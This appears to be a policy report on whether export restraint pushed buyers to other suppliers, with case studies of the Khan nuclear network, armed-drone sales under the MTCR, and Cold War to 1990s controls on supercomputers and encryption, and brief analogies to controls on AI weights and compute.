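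Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his research. He thought many or most of today's developing countries could find the same resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic machine had hardly changed, while ordinary industrial skills had improved almost everywhere. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

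If Kemp is right, the NSG was closing off enrichment sales just as buyers were ceasing to need them. The 14 countries he counts were not necessarily about to build bombs, since some had centrifuges for power-station fuel and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons by any route. His count therefore suggests that something other than access held many countries back, perhaps a lack of interest, an ally's protection or fear of the consequences. Kemp concludes that policy may need to focus again on countries' motives.

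His argument also depends on what counts as within reach. A government may be able to gather the engineers and machine tools and still take many years to get thousands of centrifuges running reliably. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) argues that buyers in illicit nuclear networks lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down, and so depend on a few suppliers, such as Pakistan, that have it. Several countries preferred to buy from Pakistan rather than attempt the modest home-built project that Kemp describes.

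### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands at an enrichment plant belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and lists of component suppliers home to Pakistan. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how his laboratory there built an aluminium centrifuge, the P-1, and later the P-2, which had a stronger steel rotor and roughly twice the output.

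Urenco's own machines owed much to an earlier transfer of know-how, also carried by one man across a border that governments were trying to guard. Gernot Zippe had developed centrifuges in the Soviet Union, and after his release in 1956 he repeated the work at the University of Virginia. According to Wood and colleagues, this led to a new generation of machines in the United States and the Urenco countries.

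Pakistan's programme still needed goods from abroad. Between 1977 and 1980, after West Germany had agreed to the NSG's rules, Pakistan smuggled in an entire West German plant for turning uranium powder into the gas that centrifuges use. China also gave substantial help, reportedly including a complete warhead design.

By the 1990s Khan and some of his colleagues were selling. Braun and Chyba call this second-tier proliferation, meaning supply by countries outside the established exporters' groups, or by companies in those countries. The network had three known customers:

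| Buyer | What it reportedly got |
|---|---|
| Iran | Two containers of surplus centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995, for $3 million |
| North Korea | Centrifuge designs and components, apparently in a barter deal for missiles |
| Libya | Most of an enrichment plant and a warhead design, for about $100 million |

Khan's network also reportedly offered a weapon design to Iraq in 1990. It may have approached Syria and others.

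The Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering made centrifuge parts for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai to hide their destination. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of the money and transport. The network reportedly bought motors and frequency converters through a Turkish company, Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri. A South African company also took part, as did European engineers Khan knew from his time in the Netherlands. "Second-tier" is a slightly misleading name, since much of the expertise came from the countries whose exports the NSG was supposed to control.

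Gheorghe treats each exporting country as a single actor because companies need government approval to export nuclear technology. Khan's suppliers avoided that check by splitting the plant into ordinary-looking parts and disguising who would use them. It is still unclear how much the Pakistani government knew, though Braun and Chyba would be surprised if Khan had arranged the North Korean deal without higher approval.

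The quantities involved made the trade easier to catch. Enriching uranium takes effort that engineers measure in separative work units, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200. The Chinese warhead design reportedly uses about 15 kilograms:

15 kg × 200 units = 3,000 units

A P-1 centrifuge does two or three units of separative work a year, so a country needs 1,000 to 1,500 of them running for a year to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The drawings fit in a briefcase, but the country also has to obtain thousands of nearly identical precision parts. North Korea tried to buy aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft maker as the customer. The authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. This kind of control is less suited to AI, because a buyer who obtains a trained model's weights has the finished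 product.

Several discoveries exposed the network. In August 2002 the media reported a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and IAEA inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium there. Iranian officials said the traces had arrived on equipment bought from another country, and the evidence pointed to Pakistan. Libya approached Britain in March 2003, hoping to end its isolation. That October the authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto and found parts for several thousand P-2 centrifuges bound for Libya. In December Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes and opened them to inspection. The search in Taranto had missed the Turkish motors and converters, which were found only when the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004.

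### Did restraint create the new suppliers?

It is hard to blame the NSG for Pakistan's enrichment industry, because Pakistan launched its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and Khan took the Urenco designs before the NSG had any guidelines. China, Italy, South Africa and West Germany had also entered the nuclear market by the mid-1970s, when sellers could still compete fairly freely. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, which could all supply sensitive technology, later joined the NSG.

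Export restraint more plausibly gave Pakistan some of its customers. France had hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran in the mid-1970s, and twenty years later Iran was buying used centrifuges from Tahir. This fits the definition of displacement, though not perfectly, because after Iran's 1979 revolution the United States would have tried to stop any such sale, with or without the NSG.

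The black market also supplied less than the open trade it replaced, and its goods were often worse. Libya paid about $100 million and never got a working plant. According to Gheorghe, few buyers dared to deal with suppliers outside the NSG because its members immediately put pressure on those who did.

Braun and Chyba feared that developing countries would trade among themselves until they no longer needed the established suppliers, making export controls irrelevant. Their fear had some basis, since North Korea appears to have bought centrifuge technology from Pakistan and supplied uranium gas to Libya. Such exchanges can save years. Pakistan took about 13 years from launching its programme to producing highly enriched uranium, and a CIA estimate at the time implied that North Korea might need only half as long. But that was a forecast, and in 2004 a senior Chinese official still doubted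 that the North Korean programme existed.

Second-tier supply also only partly explains North Korea's route to the bomb. Gheorghe credits Pakistani enrichment technology with enabling North Korea to become a nuclear state. But Braun and Chyba report that it also had a separate plutonium programme, with reactors apparently based on a 1950s British design in the published technical literature. No supplier agreement could have withdrawn that design. The CIA estimated that North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons before its 1994 agreement with the United States froze the work.

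### Delay and countries that never tried

The number of nuclear states would be low even without export rules if few countries wanted the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet Brazil had spent part of the 1970s trying to acquire the full set of plants for making nuclear fuel, so a country's attempt to buy sensitive technology does not prove that its leaders have decided to build a weapon.

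Many countries facing real threats had an American guarantee, which reduced their need for a bomb and which Washington could threaten to withdraw. Hal Brands, another contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, adds that for West Germany and South Korea it is hard to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the American troops stationed there. Unless the governments of such countries were trying to buy nuclear technology, export rules can't explain why they went without a bomb.

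For countries that were seeking weapons, the evidence that supplier restraint delayed them is much stronger than the evidence that it stopped them permanently. Before South Korea's deal for a French reprocessing plant collapsed, American analysts thought the country could have a weapon within ten years. Without the plant, its scientists found that their small laboratory could not make enough material, and a new president ended the effort by 1981. In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 before his scientists had got far beyond their first extraction of plutonium, and the next government chose a civilian programme. Libya was still waiting for parts when Gaddafi decided that better relations with the West were worth more than the weapons programme.

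In each country, delay prevented a bomb because a leader left or changed his mind before the programme was complete. In Romania, export restraint helped ensure that Ceaușescu had no bomb when the revolution overthrew him. Iran's case has lasted longer and is less settled. It had received its second container from Tahir by 1995, and it still had no known weapon when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Sanctions, negotiations and Iran's own caution may all have contributed to that delay, as well as the difficulty of buying parts.

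The great-power cooperation behind the rules has since weakened. China has supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan despite the NSG's rule against such sales to countries outside the NPT, and NSG members have argued for years over whether to admit India or Pakistan. The Quincy Institute reports that the NPT's 2022 review conference ended without agreement and that Russia and China now resist penalties on Iran and North Korea that they once supported. Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that growing rivalry would sharply increase nuclear proliferation. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute still described a wave of new nuclear states as a danger to avert, so the prediction had not yet come true, although countries can take a decade or more to build a bomb.

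## Why did armed drones spread while the United States held back?

In 1987, the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a supplier agreement meant to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its 35 members apply common guidelines through their own export laws and regularly share information about the sales they refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

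The strictest guidelines apply to Category I, which includes any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members start from "a strong presumption to deny" such sales, whatever the buyer's purpose, and rarely approve them. They may not export factories for Category I systems. Members have more freedom to sell unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 km with a lighter load, which belong to Category II.

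### How a missile rule came to cover drones

The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), lists target and reconnaissance drones in Category I alongside cruise missiles. Horowitz (2017), a political scientist who studies drones, explains why this seemed reasonable in 1987. Most drones at the time were one-way targets for testing missile accuracy or short-range surveillance aircraft. The founders feared that someone would put a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon on a drone and use it as a cruise missile. They exempted crewed aircraft, although many can also carry more than 500 kg for more than 300 km.

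Drones later became much more like ordinary aircraft. The American MQ-9 Reaper can fly for many hours, fire guided missiles and return to base, but it still counted as a missile under the Missile Technology Control Regime's range and payload test. By 2017 it was harder for the United States to sell a NATO ally an unarmed Reaper than an F-35 fighter. The regime's members decide by consensus, so the United States could not change the definition alone. From 2017 it proposed easier treatment for slower drones and revised the proposal several times to meet other members' objections, but did not get the change it wanted.

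### Selling below 500 kg

China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but in the early 1990s it promised to follow the guidelines. Its main export models, the CH-3, the CH-4B and the Wing Loong, have announced payloads just under the regime's 500 kg threshold. The Israeli company IAI did much the same with the Heron TP drones it agreed in 2015 to sell to India. The export version has a payload of 450 kg, while Israel's own version is a Category I aircraft. Navies had similarly designed cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons to stay within a treaty limit. Horowitz sees no important military difference between a drone that carries 450 kg and one that carries 500 kg. He argues that it matters more whether the buyer's armed forces can handle the large amounts of information a drone collects.

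Countries declare their own payload figures and nobody verifies them. The MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* notes that a system's real capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's figures because operators can trade payload for range. A drone that takes off with less fuel can lift more weapons. If it can still fly 300 km carrying 500 kg, it belongs in Category I regardless of the payload its maker advertises. According to the Congressional Research Service, press and expert reports name China as an exporter of Category I drones, so some of its aircraft may have been below the Category I threshold only in their declared figures.

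Turkey, like the United States, follows the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it joined in 1997. Its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than the regime's 500 kg threshold, so Turkey is free to decide on each sale. By December 2023 at least 26 states had Turkish drones, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports*. The regime can't be the whole reason that American companies sold so few armed drones, because they could have offered a smaller model if the US government had been willing to license it.

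### Who got armed drones, and from whom

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, collected data on which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Security threats such as terrorism mattered, and a desire for status also made countries more likely to pursue armed drones. A country's form of government had no statistically significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies both to pursue armed drones and to get them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies.

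*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in the magazine Majalla, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of the 18 bought them from China. Nine of those 11 buyers were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. Over the same period, a non-democracy's chance of getting armed drones was more than eight times that of a democracy.

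Only three countries had armed drones before 2011, so the earlier data could hardly have shown a difference in which kinds of country obtained them. The evidence for a later difference is much stronger. Its timing fits China's arrival as a seller, but that doesn't show whether countries bought from China because the United States had refused them or because China had started making a product they wanted.

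The same article says the United States exported armed drones only to France between 2011 and 2019. Other counts appear to conflict with this because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | US buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Armed drones exported up to June 2017 | Britain |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Armed drones exported from 2011 to 2019 | France |
| Congressional Research Service | Category I drones, armed or unarmed, up to September 2025 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy |

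Britain already had armed drones before 2011, so it was not a new holder in the later period. France is missing from the 2017 count, presumably because its Reapers did not yet carry weapons. The United States had approved arming the Reapers it sold to Italy in 2011, but that does not show that the weapons were delivered. In every count, American armed drones went to very few countries, all of them close allies.

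### Turkey overtakes China

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, including small and unarmed ones. It counts sales, leases and gifts, including deals still in progress. About 40% of the transfers went to Europe. Africa received about two transfers a year until 2019 and then nearly 13 a year.

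CNAS counted 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made roughly 45 of these sales (65%), China 18 (26%) and the United States 6 (8%). The comparison excludes all other sellers, including Israel and Iran, so these percentages are not shares of the world market. A sale of three drones also counts the same as a sale of a hundred.

Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the leading supplier. In 2022, six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought armed TB2s. Horowitz and colleagues describe China as the main supplier, rather than Turkey as in the later account, because their data end in 2019, just before most of this happened.

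### The case that American restraint caused the shift

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a refused buyer going elsewhere. In 2013 it bought American Predator drones that the maker had modified so they could not carry weapons. According to Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit*, the Emirates responded by looking to other suppliers for armed drones, and it bought China's Wing Loong, a similar aircraft. It later bought the Wing Loong II, which can carry more weapons.

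These countries' other arms purchases also suggest displacement. Madhavan uses arms-trade figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which show that China's four largest customers for armed drones were Pakistan, with about 103 ordered, Saudi Arabia with 85, the Emirates with 50 and Egypt with 42. Of the four, only Pakistan is a major buyer of Chinese arms overall. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates get most of their weapons from the West and buy little from China apart from drones and missiles. If low prices had drawn them to China, they would probably have bought more of its other weapons too.

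Several analysts also blame restraint. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a US air-power think tank that wants looser rules, argued that export limits were driving American security partners towards China. CNAS says that US adherence to the MTCR "has given rise to competition from China and Turkey". Zain Hussain, a SIPRI researcher, told Cumhuriyet (*Türkiye ‘güvenilir orta güç’ olarak sahneye çıkıyor*) that Turkey was filling markets that the traditional great powers had left empty or hesitated to enter.

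Turkey's own industry also grew partly because other countries refused to sell it arms. The United States and European countries strictly limited arms exports to Turkey after it intervened in Cyprus in 1974. In 2004 the Turkish procurement agency opened large contracts to private companies to build up domestic production. Crisis Group attributes this to foreign sanctions and to the threat from the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that has fought the Turkish state since 1984. Later sanctions seem to have pushed domestic production further. In 2020 Canada stopped Turkey from using Canadian targeting sensors on the TB2, and the Turkish company ASELSAN has since helped supply the drone's optical systems.

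However, these refusals were mostly punishments for Turkish military action, not applications of the MTCR. Turkey also had some access to foreign drones, buying nearly two dozen American surveillance drones starting in 1993 and ten Israeli ones in 2010. Baykar, which makes the TB2, had begun developing drones in 2000. Turkey is therefore a reasonable example of embargoes encouraging a country to build its own weapons, but it is weak evidence that the MTCR created a new supplier.

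### The case against

China would have become a drone exporter under almost any American policy. In *China's Drone Diplomacy*, Fiala calls China a "supplier of last resort" for armed forces in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, which supports the idea that buyers went there after being turned away by the United States. But he also attributes the exports to an industrial strategy that emphasised unmanned aircraft and helped state-owned companies find a niche in the arms market. Pakistan, which accounts for about a quarter of the Chinese armed drones in Madhavan's figures, is one of China's closest partners and buys many kinds of Chinese weapons, so China would probably have supplied it with drones even if Washington had offered Reapers.

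American policy changed in July 2020, which gives us a rough test. The Trump administration announced that it would treat certain Category I drones with a top speed of 800 km per hour or less as Category II. The Reaper is slow enough to qualify. This unilateral reinterpretation left the regime's text unchanged. By November the administration had told Congress it had approved armed drone sales to Taiwan and the Emirates. The Biden administration kept the policy.

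The United States still rarely exported armed drones up to September 2023, when the CNAS data end, although its sales should have risen if the MTCR had been the main obstacle. Despite the American approval, the Emirates made a major deal with Baykar in 2022 and reportedly planned to buy 120 TB2s. Crisis Group says that both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia seemed to see Turkish drones as an improvement on their Chinese ones, or as a way to avoid more expensive American drones that could come with political requirements.

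The test is limited because three years is a short time for an arms deal, and buyers had already trained their crews on Chinese or Turkish systems. Washington also still had other reasons to refuse sales. The result is therefore evidence against the narrow claim that the missile regime caused the shift, but weaker evidence about the effect of American caution in general, which continued after 2020.

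Price is probably the most important alternative explanation. A TB2 costs around $5 million and a Reaper an estimated $20 million, according to Crisis Group. The Reaper is more capable, but a government fighting insurgents in a remote region may prefer four TB2s, and it can better afford to lose one. Many of the African governments that bought TB2s after 2020 might never have ordered a Reaper. In that case, Turkey's lower price created new demand rather than diverting sales from the United States.

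Buyers could also see that the TB2 worked, because they had watched it destroy tanks and other targets in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Turkey delivered quickly, and some in its industry say it shares more technical knowledge and trains customers for longer than its competitors do. The Reuters article *Analysis-Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift* (Sezer and Gumrukcu, 2026) gives similar reasons for Turkey's wider arms exports, which many buyers see as cheaper, faster to arrive and more adaptable.

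US restraint probably explains why some rich governments that normally buy Western weapons bought Chinese drones in the 2010s, but it explains much less of the later boom in Turkish drone sales. Calculating how often restraint sent buyers to other suppliers would require a list of the sales that Washington refused or discouraged, and some of those requests would never have reached a formal refusal.

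### The 2025 policy change

The United States went further in September 2025, when the State Department said it would review requests for drones case by case, much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an unnamed official told Reuters the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring. At $20 million each, 100 of them would cost $2 billion.

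That is nearly as much as Baykar exported in all of 2025. The company reported $2.2 billion in exports, up from $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar maintains leadership in global UCAV exports* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Dünya reports that Baykar had signed export agreements with 37 countries. These are Baykar's own figures, and most of 2025 had passed before the American policy changed, so they can't show whether the change is winning customers back.

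Turkey's share of world arms exports doubled from 0.9% in 2016–2020 to 1.8% in 2021–2025, according to SIPRI figures that cover all weapons, not just drones. Its largest customers were Pakistan, the Emirates and Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's share in global arms exports rises between 2021-25* (2026). Pakistan and the Emirates are also among China's largest customers for armed drones, so Turkey seems to be competing with China for some buyers.

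Loosening the MTCR's rules for drones could weaken its control over missiles. Horowitz credits the regime with slowing the spread of long-range ballistic missiles, whose engines and guidance systems are hard to make and whose main producers are nearly all members. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could help justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. Horowitz argues instead that if armed drones spread widely while the regime claims to control them, governments will take all its rules less seriously. He would exempt drones, as the regime already exempts piloted aircraft.

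### What restraint did achieve

American restraint did keep some of the most capable systems scarce. By September 2025 the United States had exported Category I drones only to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime. Other buyers could get armed drones, but usually smaller or less capable ones. Crisis Group cites analysts who say that the Chinese and Iranian models that cost even less than the TB2 are less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude.

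That scarcity is fading. In 2024 Saudi Arabia ordered China's Wing Loong 10B, designed to fly very high for long periods. Baykar has also signed agreements with 16 countries for the Akıncı, which flies higher and longer than the TB2 and carries more weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* says that most buyers of the larger Turkish models already had the TB2. Buying a cheap drone can therefore lead to buying a better one, because the buyer already has trained crews and deals with the manufacturer. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* reports that Serbia and Pakistan also said they would use Chinese purchases to start their own drone programmes.

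Giving a few more countries better drones might not have changed much in wars between strong armed forces, because drones of this kind are slow and usually can't defend themselves. Against weaker defences, a less advanced drone was often enough. In 2020, for example, Azerbaijan used TB2s to help retake territory that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. In such cases, keeping Reapers scarce did little to limit the damage that countries without them could do.

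Restraint also changed who could influence how buyers used their drones. Under its 2015 export policy, the United States required recipients to follow international law, including human rights law, and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. It could stop supplying spare parts and ammunition if they broke the rules. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. China places fewer conditions on buyers, which Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, described as one of its main advantages in selling arms.

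Turkey has leverage over its customers because some of its drones use guided rockets that only Turkish companies make, and because customers depend on it for maintenance and software updates. It has not always wanted to use that leverage. When Russia complained about Ukraine's TB2s, the Turkish government suggested that it was not responsible for how customers used the drones. By refusing to sell, the United States avoided supplying weapons for wars it did not want to support, but it also gave up the chance to attach conditions. How well those conditions would have worked is uncertain, since a buyer that disliked them could have gone to China.

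### Iranian attack drones as a cheaper missile

Iran, which is not an MTCR member, has spread a different kind of drone, which flies to its target and explodes. It is a substitute for a cruise missile, usually slower and with a smaller warhead, but much cheaper. CNAS reports that Iran has sent large numbers of its Shahed and Ababil drones to Russia and Tajikistan, and to armed groups including Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The MTCR's founders had worried about drones being used as missiles, but they applied the strictest controls only to drones able to carry at least 500 kg, far more than Iran's drones need to carry.

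American restraint on Reapers can't explain this trade, because the United States would not have armed those buyers under any export policy. One-way attack drones had existed since the late 1980s, but CNAS says they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020.

By 2026 the war in Ukraine had changed the export figures. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports SIPRI data showing that the United States and Iran accounted for 86% of the world's military drone exports over the previous few years. If this share counts individual drones, it is consistent with Baykar's claim to lead the market by value, because thousands of cheap drones that explode on use can outnumber all the large reusable drones sold worldwide. The United States had become one of the largest suppliers by number while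 remaining cautious about exporting its best aircraft. It sent Ukraine many small Switchblade attack drones, but as of September 2025 it was still withholding large drones for fear that enemies would get the technology.

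## What happened when controls fell on computers and encryption software?

The US government restricted exports of both computers and encryption software. Anyone can copy encryption software for free once someone has written it, whereas even a cheap attack drone has to be made in a factory. Computers improved so fast in the 1990s that a machine under tight control one year could be ordinary office equipment a few years later.

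### Controls on the largest computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. CoCom's members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every American computer bound for a communist country needed government approval. The Ford administration let the Soviet oil and gas industries buy large American computers. Later administrations cancelled several sales in response to the Soviet Union's human rights policies and its invasion of Afghanistan.

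These controls held up well for decades. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study partly funded by the US Commerce Department, found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. The most powerful Soviet computer to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, needed ten processors to reach 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, about a decade older, had a theoretical peak of 160 million. CoCom's controls don't fully explain that gap, because the Soviet microelectronics industry was also weak.

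CoCom closed in 1994, after its members stopped agreeing on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, is much looser. Its members tell each other about the sales they refuse, but none can veto another's exports, so one member can make a sale that another has just turned down.

### A threshold that doubled every year

By the early 1980s Japan was also making supercomputers, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a score, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. Officials calculated it from the hardware alone, mainly the speed of the processors and the length of the numbers they handled, so it didn't measure how well a computer ran any particular program.

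A computer that scored 195 Mtops or more counted as a supercomputer. Makers needed a licence to export one, and licences for less trusted buyers required safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of how the machine was used. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. From 1996 the US set separate levels for different groups of countries. The table shows the level for civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India. For most of the later changes, it gives the date when governments agreed or announced them.

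| Date | Licence needed above (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about once a year. Manufacturers still complained that it lagged behind their products. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers.

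The final increase seems to have followed Intel's introduction of the Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 Itaniums scored 190,000 Mtops. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule.

### Linking ordinary processors

The score worked best when a supercomputer was a single machine built around its own special processors. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were building most large computers with the same processors they used in workstations, and customers could do some of the assembly themselves.

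Buyers could get past the threshold by buying a small version of a large machine and adding processors later. The Cray CS6400 had room for 64 processors, which its owner could add while it was running. In 1995 an entry-level machine of this type, below the threshold, cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less. The upgrade didn't require an engineer from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer might never hear about it.

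Another way to get more computing power was to connect separate workstations in a cluster, using free software to divide the work. Goodman and colleagues cite studies in which about 16 workstations matched more integrated machines on a considerable number of tasks. Clusters did best on problems whose parts could be worked on separately, such as analysing a batch of images. They did poorly at weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation repeatedly needs results from the others, because the network between workstations was 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Limits on AI training compute have a similar weakness if developers can combine smaller pieces of hardware.

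A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were clustering less powerful American computers. Some buyers also broke the rules. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM machines by evading US licensing and put them in the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

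### India builds the PARAM

India is the best-known example of a country that built a supercomputer because it could not freely buy one. According to Goodman and colleagues, India's weather bureau got a Cray X-MP in 1986, but under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Indians objected to these conditions and to the high price of foreign supercomputers, and they started developing their own. In the usual account, Indian engineers built the PARAM because the United States refused to sell India a Cray, and Washington may also have refused other sales.

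The PARAM 8600 appeared in 1992, with 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second, about nine times that of the original Cray-1. The same year, China finished testing the Galaxy-II, a more traditional design with a peak of 400 million. Mtops are roughly comparable to millions of calculations a second, so India's machine was, on paper, more than seven times as fast as the American threshold at the time.

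The PARAM's peak speed assumes that all 64 processors are always busy, but in practice they often have to wait for data from one another. A Cray was easier to program and ran a wider range of problems well. India's Center for Development of Advanced Computing employed more than a hundred software developers, and adapting programs to its parallel machines remained one of its main concerns. The peak speeds therefore do not show that the PARAM was a better computer than a Cray for Indian scientists.

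Export restraint can explain part of India's decision but probably not all of it. Indian engineers built a four-processor computer in 1986, the year the Cray arrived, so some of the interest already existed. Cost also mattered, and a cheaper Cray with the same safeguards might have attracted more buyers.

India also could not have built the PARAM without foreign suppliers. It had no factory capable of making suitable processors, so the engineers used Intel's i860 and the British transputer, which was designed to connect easily to other transputers. Both were sold commercially. The controls had restricted the finished computer but left the parts available, and most of the remaining hard work was connecting them and writing software.

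By 1995 more than 30 PARAM systems were running in India, Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain. India, which had resented controls on its own purchases, had become a small supplier to other countries, including Russia, whose access to Western technology CoCom had been set up to restrict.

American companies did much more to undermine the controls than India's success did. Workstation makers began putting several processors in one machine, and the most powerful of these machines became about a hundred times faster in three years. By 1995 they had overtaken most, if not all, of the supercomputers that India, Russia and China had designed themselves. Goodman and colleagues expected competition among Western manufacturers to make such national projects hard to justify on cost. Fast computing spread mostly because ordinary products improved, although the PARAM was a real case of displacement.

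### Can governments control a computer at all?

The Stanford study argued that export controls on computers still made sense only if some important military problems required a powerful computer, hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and the computers had features that let governments keep track of them.

Goodman and colleagues derived a lowest and a highest sensible threshold from these conditions. The lowest was the score of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control in practice. They put this at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The highest was the score needed for the least demanding military work that uncontrollable computers could not yet do. One group of research and design tasks needed about 7,000 Mtops or more, and a group of battlefield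 tasks needed about 10,000 or more.

In mid-1995 a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops was still feasible. By the study's forecast, computers that export controls couldn't contain would be able to do the first group of tasks within about two years. The computing power a task needs doesn't rise over time, and better software can reduce it. For example, engineers designed the American F-22 fighter on a Cray that scored 958 Mtops, far below what the study considered controllable by 1995. A country with such a computer would still need the engineers and factories to design and build a fighter.

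The US government relied on the study when it relaxed its rules in 1996. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

The first criticism has some merit. The Stanford researchers admitted that controllability was partly a matter of judgment. Cray and Silicon Graphics told them they were confident they knew where nearly all their machines were, but less sure how many processors each one now contained. Later events support the study's forecast that ordinary computers would keep getting closer to the threshold, but not necessarily its claim about exactly when governments lost control.

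*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman and Wolcott's second study, this time with Patrick Homer, examined whether the three conditions still held. It provided much of the basis for the higher thresholds of 1999.

### Key lengths and free software

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. The simplest attack is to try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many:

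2⁵⁶ / 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

Until late 1996, US rules treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. It let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to develop products with "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user retrieve the key. Many of the companies' customers did not want anyone else to be able to retrieve their keys.

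In December 1998 the Wassenaar members removed controls on encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also began to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits, which the arrangement had previously exempted. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) warned that the revision might reverse some of the earlier liberalisation.

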